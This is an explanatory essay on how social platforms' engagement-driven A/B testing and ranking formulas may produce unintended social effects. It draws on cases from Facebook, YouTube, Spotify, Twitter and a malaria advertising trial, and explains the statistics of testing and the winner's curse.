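# Engagement optimisation by experiment on social platforms and its unintended social effects

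## What engagement experiments are and what counts as an unintended effect

Large social platforms, video services and dating apps use engagement optimisation by experiment to decide what their products look like. A company picks a number that measures use of the product, such as daily visitors or minutes watched. Its staff test changes on randomly chosen users, keep the changes that raise the number, and rework or drop the rest. Some people claim that years of this have also changed things nobody at the companies set out to change, including how people feel, how they spend time with each other, whether they find partners and how many children they have. Judging that claim requires a few definitions, and the example of a single notification can introduce most of them.

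### A notification test

Engineers at a video app might suspect that more people would return if the app timed its notifications better instead of spreading them evenly over the day. *TIM* (2024) describes a test of this kind. The engineers randomly divided users into three groups. One group received notifications at even intervals, another received them according to how often users in general click at different times of day, and new software controlled the timing for the third. The same algorithm set the number of notifications in every group, so that only the timing differed.

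Compared with even spacing, the new software raised the share of notifications that people clicked by 1 per cent, the number of people using the app on a given day by 0.1 per cent and total watch time by 0.066 per cent. The engineers also tracked the share of users who switched notifications off, and required it to stay flat. A measure that a change must not worsen if it is to launch is a guardrail metric. This one rose by 0.448 per cent, with a p-value of 0.47, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big nearly half the time if the timing made no difference. The engineers counted it as neutral. (Neutral here means that they could not tell the rise from noise, which is weaker than showing that nobody was driven to switch off.)

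A company usually launches the change after a result like that. Engineers at Kuaishou, a large short-video platform, rebuilt the software that picks which videos and creators to put in notifications. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *HGenPush* that daily users rose by 0.181 per cent and that the system is now in service. On an app with 100 million daily users, even a rise this small would mean 181,000 more daily users.

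The engineers in both cases relied on an A/B test, an experiment in which a company randomly gives each user one of two or more versions of a product and compares the groups' behaviour. If users could choose the new timing, the keenest might choose it, and they would have opened the app more often anyway. Random assignment balances keenness, age and free time between the groups. As *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains, any difference must then come from the change itself or from random noise.

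Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, comments, shares, swipes and return visits. Here the term does not imply interest or enthusiasm, as it would in ordinary speech. A person who opens an app in irritation to clear a red notification dot is as engaged as one who opens it with pleasure.

A ranking system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders the items by a score. Apps need one for notifications because they have far more to announce than anyone would tolerate. Instagram uses machine-learning models to choose who gets a notification, when, and with what content, according to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025). Meta trains these models on click probability and other measures such as time spent. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* also lists a prediction of whether a person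 will turn off push notifications, based partly on how many notifications of that type the person has clicked and how long ago they were last active.

Optimisation happens at two levels. The ranking system chooses an item to show one person at one moment, and A/B tests let the company choose between ranking systems, button colours or sign-up screens. A company can do either without the other. For example, it could show posts in chronological order and still test the feed's layout for engagement.

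### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of the outcome people care about. Meta (2022) explained that Instagram used the predicted probability of a click as a proxy for a notification's quality to the user, and dropped notifications that scored too low.

Engagement is often a reasonable stand-in for what users want. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes a LinkedIn test in which new members received one or two notifications in their first week, encouraging them to build their network. Average engagement rose, mainly among the members most at risk of no longer using the site. Those members may well have wanted to use it more when they joined.

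An engagement metric can also mislead when no one behaves badly. Instagram used a click model to filter its daily digest notifications, and people clicked a larger share of those it let through. But many of these went to people who already used Instagram heavily and could have seen the same stories without a reminder, so their clicks overstated the notifications' effect.

People discussing proxies tend to blur two gaps between a click and a benefit to the user. The first is between a short-term business measure and a long-term one. The standard problem in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is to predict daily users six months from now from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. The second gap is between the long-term business measure and the user's own interests, since a person can open an app every day for six months and wish they hadn't. Companies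 lose money when they misjudge six-month use, so they have good reason to study how well a week of clicks predicts it. They have much weaker reason to find out whether six months of visits improved anyone's life.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg gives an example from Spotify, where he works as a data scientist. Spotify wants listeners to stay for the long term, but that takes months to observe, so a team might track how often people press "like" on a song. If the team leaves the button alone, a like is decent evidence that the listener means to return to the song. Suppose the team then enlarges the button and adds an animation, and likes rise by 20 per cent. The extra likes come from the button's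 design rather than the music, so they don't help predict who will stay. Schultzberg has seen real experiments in which likes rose this way and the long-term measure barely moved.

He allows that raising likes by any means would work if liking a song itself caused people to stay. But the team would have to know that the effect on staying comes through likes and would continue to do so when likes are far more common than before, and teams rarely know either of these things.

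If a team tests two hundred variants and keeps whichever ones raise likes, some of the winners will have offered better songs and others will have made the like button easier to press, for example by enlarging it. A design that raises likes without serving listeners better can therefore reach every user, even though no designer intended this.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen effects

An effect is intended if the people who made the decision wanted it, either as their goal or as a means to it. It is foreseen if they expected it. An unintended effect can be foreseen, although people often use "unintended consequence" to mean a surprise. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug with a known side effect expects some patients to feel sick but does not want them to.

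In the notification case, the engineers intend to increase visits. They foresee that some people will find the messages tiresome, so they track the rate at which people switch them off. Meta wrote that training its models for engagement risks showing people the same creators over and over, and that notifications may then feel like spam and lead people to disable them. Meta had recognised this unwanted effect and was trying to reduce it.

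Now suppose that the new timing tends to catch people at dinner, and that families talk less as a result. If nobody on the team thought of this, the effect is unforeseen. If a researcher at the company later measures it and the company leaves the timing alone, the effect is still unintended, but from then on the company foresees it and permits it. Whether the company foresaw the effect matters for blame and for what kind of evidence is relevant. Internal documents can show what people wanted or expected, but even a memo written in alarm does not establish that the harm occurred. A good measurement of the harm also leaves open whether anyone knew about it.

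The dinner example also involves people who may not have the app, such as a partner or child. Harm to them differs from harm to a user because a user who has had enough can switch off notifications or delete the app, and the company will see the loss in its figures, though late and incompletely. People without the app have no notifications to switch off or account to close. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on somebody outside the transaction, an externality.

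In the position paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) argues that engagement objectives in general count the user's immediate behaviour and the company's growth but omit the user's long-term cognitive health and the welfare of non-users affected by misinformation and polarisation. This seems to describe the usual measures correctly, but it does not show that the omissions cause harm. A company can leave sleep out of its objective without harming anyone's sleep, if nothing that raises engagement happens to disturb it.

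Users also affect one another, so studying people one at a time misses some effects. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) separates how testing influences an individual's decisions from how those decisions scale up to collective behaviour, which may depend on the structure of the network connecting people.

### Four links from an objective to a social trend

Anyone who says that platform optimisation caused a social change is making four claims at once. In the dinner example they are these:

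1. The objective changed the design. The app sends notifications at dinner because the company was trying to raise daily use, and it would not have done so otherwise. (It might have copied a competitor, or users might have asked for evening messages.)
2. The design changed behaviour. People pick up their phones at dinner more than they did under the old timing.
3. The behaviour changed relationships or health. The minutes on the phone replaced conversation, and did not merely replace television.
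4. The change was large enough to explain the trend. If family conversation has declined across a whole country, this cause accounts for a good part of the decline.

Evidence for one claim is often weak or useless for another. A/B tests, most of which are held by the companies, are excellent evidence that a design changed behaviour inside an app. But they usually measure only what happens in the app, so they don't show whether the extra minutes spent there came out of conversation, television or work. If an outside researcher paid people to give up their phones for a month and found that they talked more at dinner, that would be good evidence about the effect of phones. It would not show that optimisation was responsible, because a phone full of apps that nobody had A/B tested might have had the same effect.

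People most often skip the claim about the size of an effect, which rough arithmetic can help estimate. Suppose that over ten years the share of families who talk over dinner on most evenings fell from 60 to 50 per cent, that half of all families use the app, and that the new timing lowers the share among those families by 2 percentage points. The timing would then account for 1 point of the 10-point fall. It would be a real harm and worth undoing, but only a minor cause of the decline.

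Small effects can still matter, because platforms launch many small changes and their effects can add up. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) similarly note in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that one serving of fruit or vegetables may hardly alter a person's risk of cancer but still matter across a population. However, the total effect needs its own evidence, because the effects of separate changes can overlap. If ten features compete for the same half-hour of a user's free time, for example, their separate effects can't simply be added together.

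The uncertainties also compound. If each of the four claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### Why dating and births are a hard test

The most obvious difficulty is time. Sigerson and colleagues report that platform experiments typically last between three days and three months, and even the slow outcome in their standard problem is only six months away. A couple who meet during an experiment might have a child five years later, or never. Even a child conceived on the first day of a three-month test would normally be born long after it ended.

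A/B tests also normally assign users individually, whereas a relationship involves two people. A user with the new version of a dating app may meet someone who has the old version, or someone at work who doesn't use a dating app. Whether the couple stays together depends on both people, so the outcome can't be neatly assigned to either group.

The testing software at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft computes more than 1,000 metrics for each experiment, according to Kohavi and colleagues. They mention metrics for engagement, such as page views and clicks; money, such as revenue and subscriptions; and the running of the service, such as delays and crashes. None of these categories would give a team a guardrail against lower birth rates. Often the unintended effect is that something doesn't happen. If someone stays home and misses the party where they would have met a partner, no company has a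 log entry for that.

Governments count births well, and researchers asking whether smartphones lowered birth rates have had to work from public registers and surveys. They can usually compare places or periods with more or less access to a technology, but the effect of a particular app's objective is much harder to isolate. Housing costs, contraception, schooling and work may also have changed over the same years.

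## Choosing the number to optimise

Suppose the managers of a social platform want its feed to be useful. The software has to rank hundreds of posts each time somebody opens the app, but the company has no record of how useful any of them was. It does record what people click, like and share, so its staff use those actions as a proxy for usefulness. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, write that predictions of such behaviour largely drive what each person sees on social media, news, music and shopping sites.

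### From predicted actions to a score

The usual ranking formula is a weighted sum, with one term for each action that the company counts:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reshare × probability of a reshare) + …

Each probability is an estimate of how likely this user is to take that action if this post appears. Each weight is the number of points the company awards for the action. The score is therefore the number of points the post would earn on average. Companies can also give negative weights to actions such as reporting abuse.

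The probabilities come from a model that engineers train on a very large number of logged records, each showing what a user did after a post appeared on their screen. The model also uses facts that were available beforehand, such as who wrote the post and how often the user has replied to that person. Engineers can check its predictions against what users did. If it gives each of a thousand posts a 10 per cent chance of a like, about a hundred should get one.

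Somebody has to decide that a comment is worth 30 likes, because the logs don't show this directly. Staff may use their own judgement, or survey users about which posts they valued and fit the weights to the answers. They may also run an A/B test that gives comments 15 points for some users and 30 for others, then keep whichever version brings more people back. In that case, engagement determines the weights as well as the actions they apply to.

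Here are two posts under a formula with three terms:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Reshare | 5 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| Long comment | 30 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| **Score** | | | **0.175** | | **0.370** |

The formula ranks post B above post A, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like post A. About four-fifths of post B's score comes from a 1 per cent chance of a long comment. If the company cut the weight of a long comment below about 5.6 points, post A would rank higher. Post A might be a photo of a friend's new puppy, and post B an argument about parking. A long comment earns 30 points whether it is kind or abusive, unless engineers build a separate prediction to tell them apart.

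### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube's recommendations mainly aimed to increase views, which a misleading title or thumbnail could attract even if people left within seconds. In 2012 YouTube shifted its suggested videos, and later its search results, towards watch time. It told creators that the old approach had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping people watching.

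Clicks and watch time can rank videos differently. Suppose one video has a 10 per cent chance of being clicked each time YouTube suggests it, and people who click watch for 30 seconds on average. Another has a 4 per cent chance, and people who click watch for five minutes on average. The first gets more clicks, but YouTube can expect only 3 seconds of watching per suggestion, against 12 seconds for the second.

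Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20 per cent as soon as YouTube started optimising for watch time. A team that judged its tests by views would have rejected the change. YouTube could launch it only because its managers had already decided that views were the wrong number to optimise.

Watch time can also mislead. A one-minute video may explain how to reset a boiler just as well as a ten-minute one, but the longer video can get ten times the watch time. A blog post by Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of online content, makes a similar point about search engines. If somebody asks when Barack Obama was born and the results page shows the date, they have no reason to click, so a click would be a sign that the page had failed.

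### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the company's product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. According to Surge AI, staff measured progress towards the new goal by counting comments, likes and shares from friends and family, which are also forms of engagement.

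*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, gives some of the weights Facebook used. A like earned 1 point. As of January 2018, a reshare earned 5 and a text comment 15 to 30. The weights in the table above are close to these. Facebook adjusted its formula constantly, so each figure holds only for its date.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported for the Washington Post that Facebook's formula counted an "angry" emoji reaction as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline singles out anger when the same weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad". Still, a post that drew angry reactions gained five times as much per reaction as a post that drew only likes.

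Facebook introduced this weight in 2017, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Its researchers soon suspected a problem, and one employee warned that controversial posts might outnumber agreeable ones in people's feeds and that the change might let in more spam and clickbait.

Publishers and political parties complained too. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, from internal documents, that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had written to Facebook in 2018. He said that the most divisive material was spreading best after the change, and that this gave publishers a reason to make more of it. Parties in Europe told Facebook's staff much the same. One party's team in Poland estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. These accounts are good evidence of how publishers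 and parties understood their incentives, but I think they are much weaker evidence of Facebook's effect on politics, since politicians also attack each other for other reasons and may prefer to blame an algorithm.

 Nobody compared their posts with what they would have written under the old formula.

A writer for Surge AI, who says he worked at YouTube and Twitter, claims that the Facebook experiments that raised meaningful social interactions the most also tended to boost low-quality content the most. This would be stronger evidence than the complaints because it concerns experiments, but he gives no figures or documents.

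Facebook later cut the reaction weights. By September 2020 a reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and the company eventually set the weight for anger to zero. After that, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change (Nieman Lab 2021, summarising the Post's story). By the end, then, the weight was affecting what people saw without adding any activity that Facebook could detect. The finding concerns the contents of the feed, which outside audits of ranked feeds also examine, and does not show how the change affected anybody's mood or opinions.

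### Why proxies fail

Even an unbiased proxy contains some error, and choosing the post with the highest score tends to favour posts whose error is high as well as those whose value is high. Suppose a feed has 200 candidate posts, and each post's score is its true value to the user plus an unrelated error of the same typical size. If both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring post will on average score about 3.9 units above the mean (one unit being the standard deviation of true value) but be worth only about 1.9, compared with about 2.7 for the best post available. The user still does much better than with a post chosen at random, so this sort of error only reduces the gain. Making users worse off than before requires a more serious flaw, such as a feature that raises a post's score while lowering its value. Provocation may be such a feature when posts are scored by comments.

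A proxy can also stop tracking value at extremes. Among people who watch between 5 and 30 minutes of video a day, those who watch more may well enjoy it more, but someone who watches for six hours may be unable to sleep. The company learns the link between proxy and value from ordinary amounts of use, and its optimisation then pushes people towards amounts for which it has little data.

People also adapt to the measure. Before Facebook awarded points for comments, a long thread under a post was fair evidence that the post had started a conversation. Once publishers know about the points, they can end every post with a provocative question to earn more of them. The Polish party described this kind of adaptation. It can happen without anyone at the platform doing anything new, unlike Schultzberg's enlarged like button, where the platform's own team weakened the measure.

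### When people do not want what they choose

These problems could arise even at a company that cares more about its users than about traffic. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants only to make its users happy. Such a platform would still have to infer what users want from what they do, and people sometimes do things they would rather not. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will move the bowl.

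Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen. The considered one looks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
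- *p* is the chance that an item sets off the impulse to go on to the next one. The authors call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. The user starts by watching what they wanted to watch, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and yields a net *v* − *W* for each. After that they would like to leave, but they carry on until an item fails to set off the impulse. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs them *W*. Therefore:

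expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if expected welfare is below zero. With *v* at 3 and *W* at 1, the equations give these results:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
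| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Much more moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test of either nine-item version against the starting point would show average session length growing from five items to nine. The company would probably launch either version on that result, although one nearly doubles the user's welfare and the other cuts it by 40 per cent.

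In the last row, engagement climbs steadily as a company makes its content more moreish, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, because content that grabs people may also be better. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.80. Engagement is then a good guide to welfare only until *p* reaches about 0.55, when welfare peaks and sessions last about six items. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.94, when they last nearly 20 items and welfare has fallen to zero.

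Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can give users less welfare than other available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's considered interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

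Treating the considered self as the real one is open to objection. Someone who planned to watch for ten minutes and watched for forty may have enjoyed the whole session and been wrong about the plan. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much a session will benefit them. If they are too optimistic, they will keep opening an app that makes them worse off, and the company won't see the sudden departures that might have warned it. Most importantly, the argument is theoretical. It shows that more use can mean less welfare, but estimating how often this happens would require data on *p* for real feeds. Researchers could collect some by asking users how long they had meant to stay and comparing the answers with how long they stayed.

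### Who saw the malaria adverts

The choice of objective can also affect who a message reaches. From July 2020 to January 2021 the charity Malaria No More ran adverts on Facebook and Instagram in India, urging people to sleep under mosquito nets and to seek treatment within 24 hours of a fever. The campaign's objective was engagement, which *From Clicks to Care* (Donati, 2025) lists as reactions, comments and video views. The charity spent $202,000 and reached about 130 million users. Its staff switched off adverts that drew little response and moved the money to the popular ones.

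Donati, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Facebook Ads Prevent Malaria?*, evaluated the campaign by randomly assigning half of 80 districts in three states to receive the adverts. They dropped one district from the analysis because two shared the name Balrampur and they could not tell which group it was in. They surveyed 8,257 people recruited through Facebook and obtained monthly malaria counts from health facilities. They deliberately recruited people from different types of house, because households in solid houses of brick, stone or concrete were 43 per cent less likely to report recent malaria than those in houses made partly or wholly of mud, straw or tin.

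In solid houses that had nets, the share of household members who slept under one rose 6.8 percentage points, from 61 per cent. The share of households in solid houses that reported any malaria since the launch was 2.4 points lower than the 5.5 per cent in districts without adverts. The researchers found no significant effect on either measure in other houses. In the health records, monthly cases fell 6.2 per million people in urban areas and did not change significantly in rural areas, where malaria is more common.

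The likely explanations were that the adverts had failed to persuade people in the poorer houses or that too few of those people had seen them. The researchers therefore ran a second trial, in which they sent the adverts directly to a random half of the participants for two weeks. The final sample was 1,542 people. Net use rose by about 8 points in both kinds of house. The researchers concluded that the adverts worked on the people at higher risk and that the original campaign had not reached enough of them.

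Cost is a plausible reason. Donati and colleagues estimate that reaching people in the poorer houses through their recruitment adverts could cost almost ten times as much as reaching people in solid ones. Columbia Business School, where Donati works, reports a much smaller gap, saying it cost almost twice as much to ensure that a poorer or rural person saw the campaign's advert. On either figure, a system that maximises reactions on a fixed budget will tend to spend it on richer people.

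Donati, Rao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Can Facebook Ads Prevent Malaria?*, a revision under the same title. They stress that the campaign's average effects in the surveys were small and statistically insignificant, describe the comparison between richer and poorer households as post hoc, and say the results are consistent with delivery problems. Their caution seems right. In the second trial, for example, the estimated difference between the two kinds of house was zero, but the margin of error was about 11 points either way, larger than the effect of the adverts.

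The trials also did not vary the objective. Delivery software was plausibly responsible, since *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) found that Facebook could deliver adverts to a skewed audience even when the advertiser had not targeted them that way. But to isolate the effect of optimising for engagement, researchers would need to run the same adverts on the same budget with an engagement objective in some districts and a different objective in others.

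An alternative is to maximise the number of people who see the adverts. *Doctors and Nurses Social Media Ads Reduced Holiday Travel and COVID-19 infections* (2021) used this "reach" objective for Covid-19 messages in the United States, although Facebook's advert auction still gave an advantage to adverts that Facebook predicted would engage people. In India a reach objective might have missed many of the same households, because the cheapest way to reach many people is to skip those who are expensive to reach.

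## Running the tests and launching the winners

Suppose a video app waits five seconds between videos, and a team wants to cut the wait to two. The company has already chosen minutes watched as the number to raise, so the team has to find out whether the shorter wait raises it. The steps would be much the same at any large platform.

### One test from start to finish

The team begins with the hypothesis that a shorter wait between videos will lead fewer people to leave, so average watch time will rise. It should commit to average watch time as its one measure before it sees any data. If the company's software computes a thousand metrics, about fifty will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if the shorter wait does nothing.

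Software then assigns users to groups, typically by scrambling each person's ID into an effectively random number and splitting people on the result, so that somebody who gets the two-second wait today also gets it tomorrow. The team checks the split before it reads any results. If it asked for equal groups and one has 50.5 per cent of two million users, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. A more likely explanation is a fault, such as a version that crashes before it records the visit.

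The change has to improve average watch time, the primary metric. The team also picks guardrails, perhaps crashes, the share of people who switch off autoplay and the number who delete the app.

The number of users the team needs depends on how much viewing time varies from user to user. Suppose people watch for 30 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, because many barely open the app and a few watch for hours. The average viewing times of two random groups will differ slightly even if the change has no effect. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical size of this chance difference, its standard error, is *σ*√(2/*n*).

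By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5 per cent of the time when a change does nothing. Teams usually also want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the sample size from these two conventions. The real effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, because 80 per cent of estimates will then land above the threshold. Setting the effect equal to 2.8*σ*√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 15.7, which they round up:

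users per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

In the example the variance is 40², or 1,600.

| Change to detect | In minutes a day | Users per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.5 | 11,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 28 million |

Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a change one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people. Companies can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for how much each person used the app before the test. If use before and during the test has a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64 per cent of the variance. Detecting a 0.1 per cent change then still takes about 10 million people per group, which is more users than most companies have.

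The team then has to turn the sample size into a number of days, which can be tricky, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes. Most of Tuesday's visitors also came on Monday, so each extra day adds fewer new people than the last. Teams usually run a test for whole weeks, because people use apps differently at weekends. They should also fix the end date in advance, because a team that checks the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference will find one about 19 per cent of the time even when the change does nothing.

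Suppose that after two weeks the shorter wait has raised watch time by 0.6 per cent, give or take 0.35 points, and no guardrail has moved significantly. Schultzberg says that Spotify decides whether to launch by judging the whole scorecard, including whether the success metrics improved and the guardrails stayed within acceptable bounds. The team would probably launch on that basis. Spotify often leaves 10 per cent of users on the old version for several more weeks so it can compare, for example, how many people still use the service after six weeks.

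### Two hundred small launches

The larger companies start more than 100 new test versions every business day, according to Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer. If a tenth succeed, a company could launch 200 in about a month, although these would be spread over many products and aims.

Two examples with invented numbers show how launches add up. In the first, a company launches 200 changes to one app, and each raises use by 0.1 per cent. The gains compound, so use rises by about 22 per cent in total (1.001²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.22). Somebody who used the app for 30 minutes a day would now use it for nearly 37.

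In the second, each of the same 200 changes also lowers something else by 0.05 per cent, such as the time people spend talking to their families. That leaves 0.9995²⁰⁰ of the original amount, a loss of about 10 per cent. An hour of conversation a day would shrink to about 54 minutes. (Both sums assume that the effects don't overlap.)

The company can easily miss the second effect even if it looks for it. Suppose it surveys 1 per cent of the people in each test about their conversations, which gives 280,000 answers per group in a test big enough to detect the 0.1 per cent gain in use. If the answers vary as much as watch time does, relative to their average, a loss of 0.05 per cent will show up as significant harm in about 3.4 per cent of tests, compared with 2.5 per cent if the changes did no harm. Over 200 tests, that means about seven warnings instead of five, a difference nobody could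 detect by reading the results one at a time.

A stricter guardrail might not help. The company could require proof that each change lowers conversation by less than 0.1 per cent, but all 200 changes would meet that standard. Each test also compares the new version with the current one, which already includes the earlier losses.

On the same assumptions, detecting the combined effect of all 200 changes would take only about 3,000 answers each from people who had all of them and people who had none. But the company would need to have kept a group without the changes and thought to ask about conversation.

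### A design that nobody planned

Repeated testing can produce an app that keeps people on it for hours, even if nobody set out to design one. Suppose one team shortens the wait between videos, and another removes the line telling people that they have seen everything new from their friends. A third adds a badge for unread messages, and a fourth sends a notification whenever a friend comments on somebody else's post. Each team has a sensible reason, and each change raises use slightly. Together, the changes remove most of the moments when a person would have put the phone down.

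A company's choice of which changes to launch can cause harm by itself, even if the proposals are harmless on average. Suppose staff propose 2,000 changes whose effects on use and on sleep both average zero, but changes that raise use tend to lower sleep a little (a correlation of −0.3). The company measures only use and launches the 200 changes that raise it most. If both sets of effects follow a bell curve, and those on sleep have a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, the launched changes will lower sleep by an average of about 0.05 per cent each. Together they will lower it by about 10 per cent, as in the conversation example.

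This result depends on the correlation. If it were zero, the 200 launches wouldn't change people's sleep. If it were positive, people would sleep better, again without anyone planning it. Nobody can learn the correlation for a real product from engagement metrics alone, so the argument shows how harm could arise without anyone planning it, but not whether it did. It also doesn't clear the company of responsibility, because people there chose the metric and the launch rule.

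### Why winners look better than they are

Some of the changes that win tests have no effect. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, with 80 per cent power. It will detect about 80 of the ideas that work. About 22 of the other 900 will also appear to win, because chance alone produces a significant rise in 2.5 per cent of tests of ineffective changes. More than a fifth of the winners will therefore have no effect. With only 20 per cent power, that share would be more than half. The 10 per cent success rate in this example is realistic, as Kohavi and colleagues give the same figure for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, along with 8 per cent for Airbnb's search and 33 per cent for Microsoft.

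The measured gains of genuine winners are usually too large as well, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. With 1.1 million users per group, the team testing the shorter wait needs an estimate of at least 0.35 per cent to reach significance. If the true gain is 0.1 per cent, the team can get a significant result only when chance inflates the estimate to at least three and a half times the true gain.

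The problem of testing on too few people is worst on small websites. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* discusses a published test in which a new page supposedly raised sales or sign-ups by 337 per cent. Twelve of the 75 visitors who saw the new page responded, compared with three of the 82 who saw the old one. The site would have needed about 41,600 visitors per group to detect a 10 per cent rise reliably.

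Large replications confirm that published gains tend to shrink. One well-known study found that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55 per cent, but *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) found minimal or no effect in much larger tests. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reported eight replications, with a median of 2.4 million users, covering rounded buttons and three other popular design changes. Every effect was substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Having too few users can also lead a company to use a proxy. Even with samples this large, the experimenters could not measure revenue or purchases precisely enough in a practical length of time, so they used proxies such as clicks.

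Big platforms have the problem too, because they look for much smaller effects. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats. They shrank each estimate towards zero, by more when it was noisy relative to its size, and this cut the average error by about 21 per cent. They note that fewer, better-designed tests would also help, but consider this undesirable because the company would test fewer ideas. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias would remain even with infinitely many tests of the same size.

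Novelty can inflate a result no matter how many users are in the test. Suppose people tap a new button out of curiosity, and use is 1 per cent higher than usual in the first week, 0.4 per cent higher in the second and no higher after that. A two-week test would show an average rise of 0.7 per cent, and the company would launch a button with no lasting effect.

Team targets make these problems worse. Schultzberg writes that companies often judge teams on quarterly metrics, so a team can win praise for raising a proxy and be working on something else by the time anyone learns that the long-term measure stayed flat. Mudd and colleagues say that companies also add up the estimated effects of launches, for example by business unit and year, to decide where to invest. A unit with many noisy winners will look more productive than it is. This can happen without dishonesty, but staff do have a reason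 to prefer whichever analysis looks best. Kohavi once asked a group for the numbers behind a "significant" gain and found that it was nowhere near significant. The group explained that the gain became significant once they switched on an option to remove extreme values.

Users therefore get more engagement features than the real gains justify. For the same reason, anyone who adds up the gains companies claim for their launches will overstate how much testing has changed people's behaviour.

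### Extra likes on Twitter

A test's average can also hide large differences between users. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, studied what people do when their posts get more attention. The experiment covered 4.9 million Twitter users who posted during about two weeks in September 2021. Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of posts by a randomly chosen third of them by 16, which might lift a post from 300th place in a feed to 100th. The researchers then measured how much both groups used Twitter in the two weeks after the boost ended.

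Boosted users received 724 likes, retweets and replies on average during the experiment, against 269 for the others. Popular accounts probably received most of the extra engagement, since the median was 8 in both groups. Afterwards, boosted users spent about six minutes longer on Twitter over two weeks (26 seconds a day), a rise of 1 per cent. They also posted and liked slightly more.

The researchers used machine learning to estimate how different kinds of user would respond to one additional like, retweet or reply. The average response was about 8 seconds of extra use over two weeks. Among the most responsive 1 per cent it was 2.4 minutes, about 20 times the average for everyone else. These users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit on fewer days, which fits people who were drifting away but could be brought back by a little attention.

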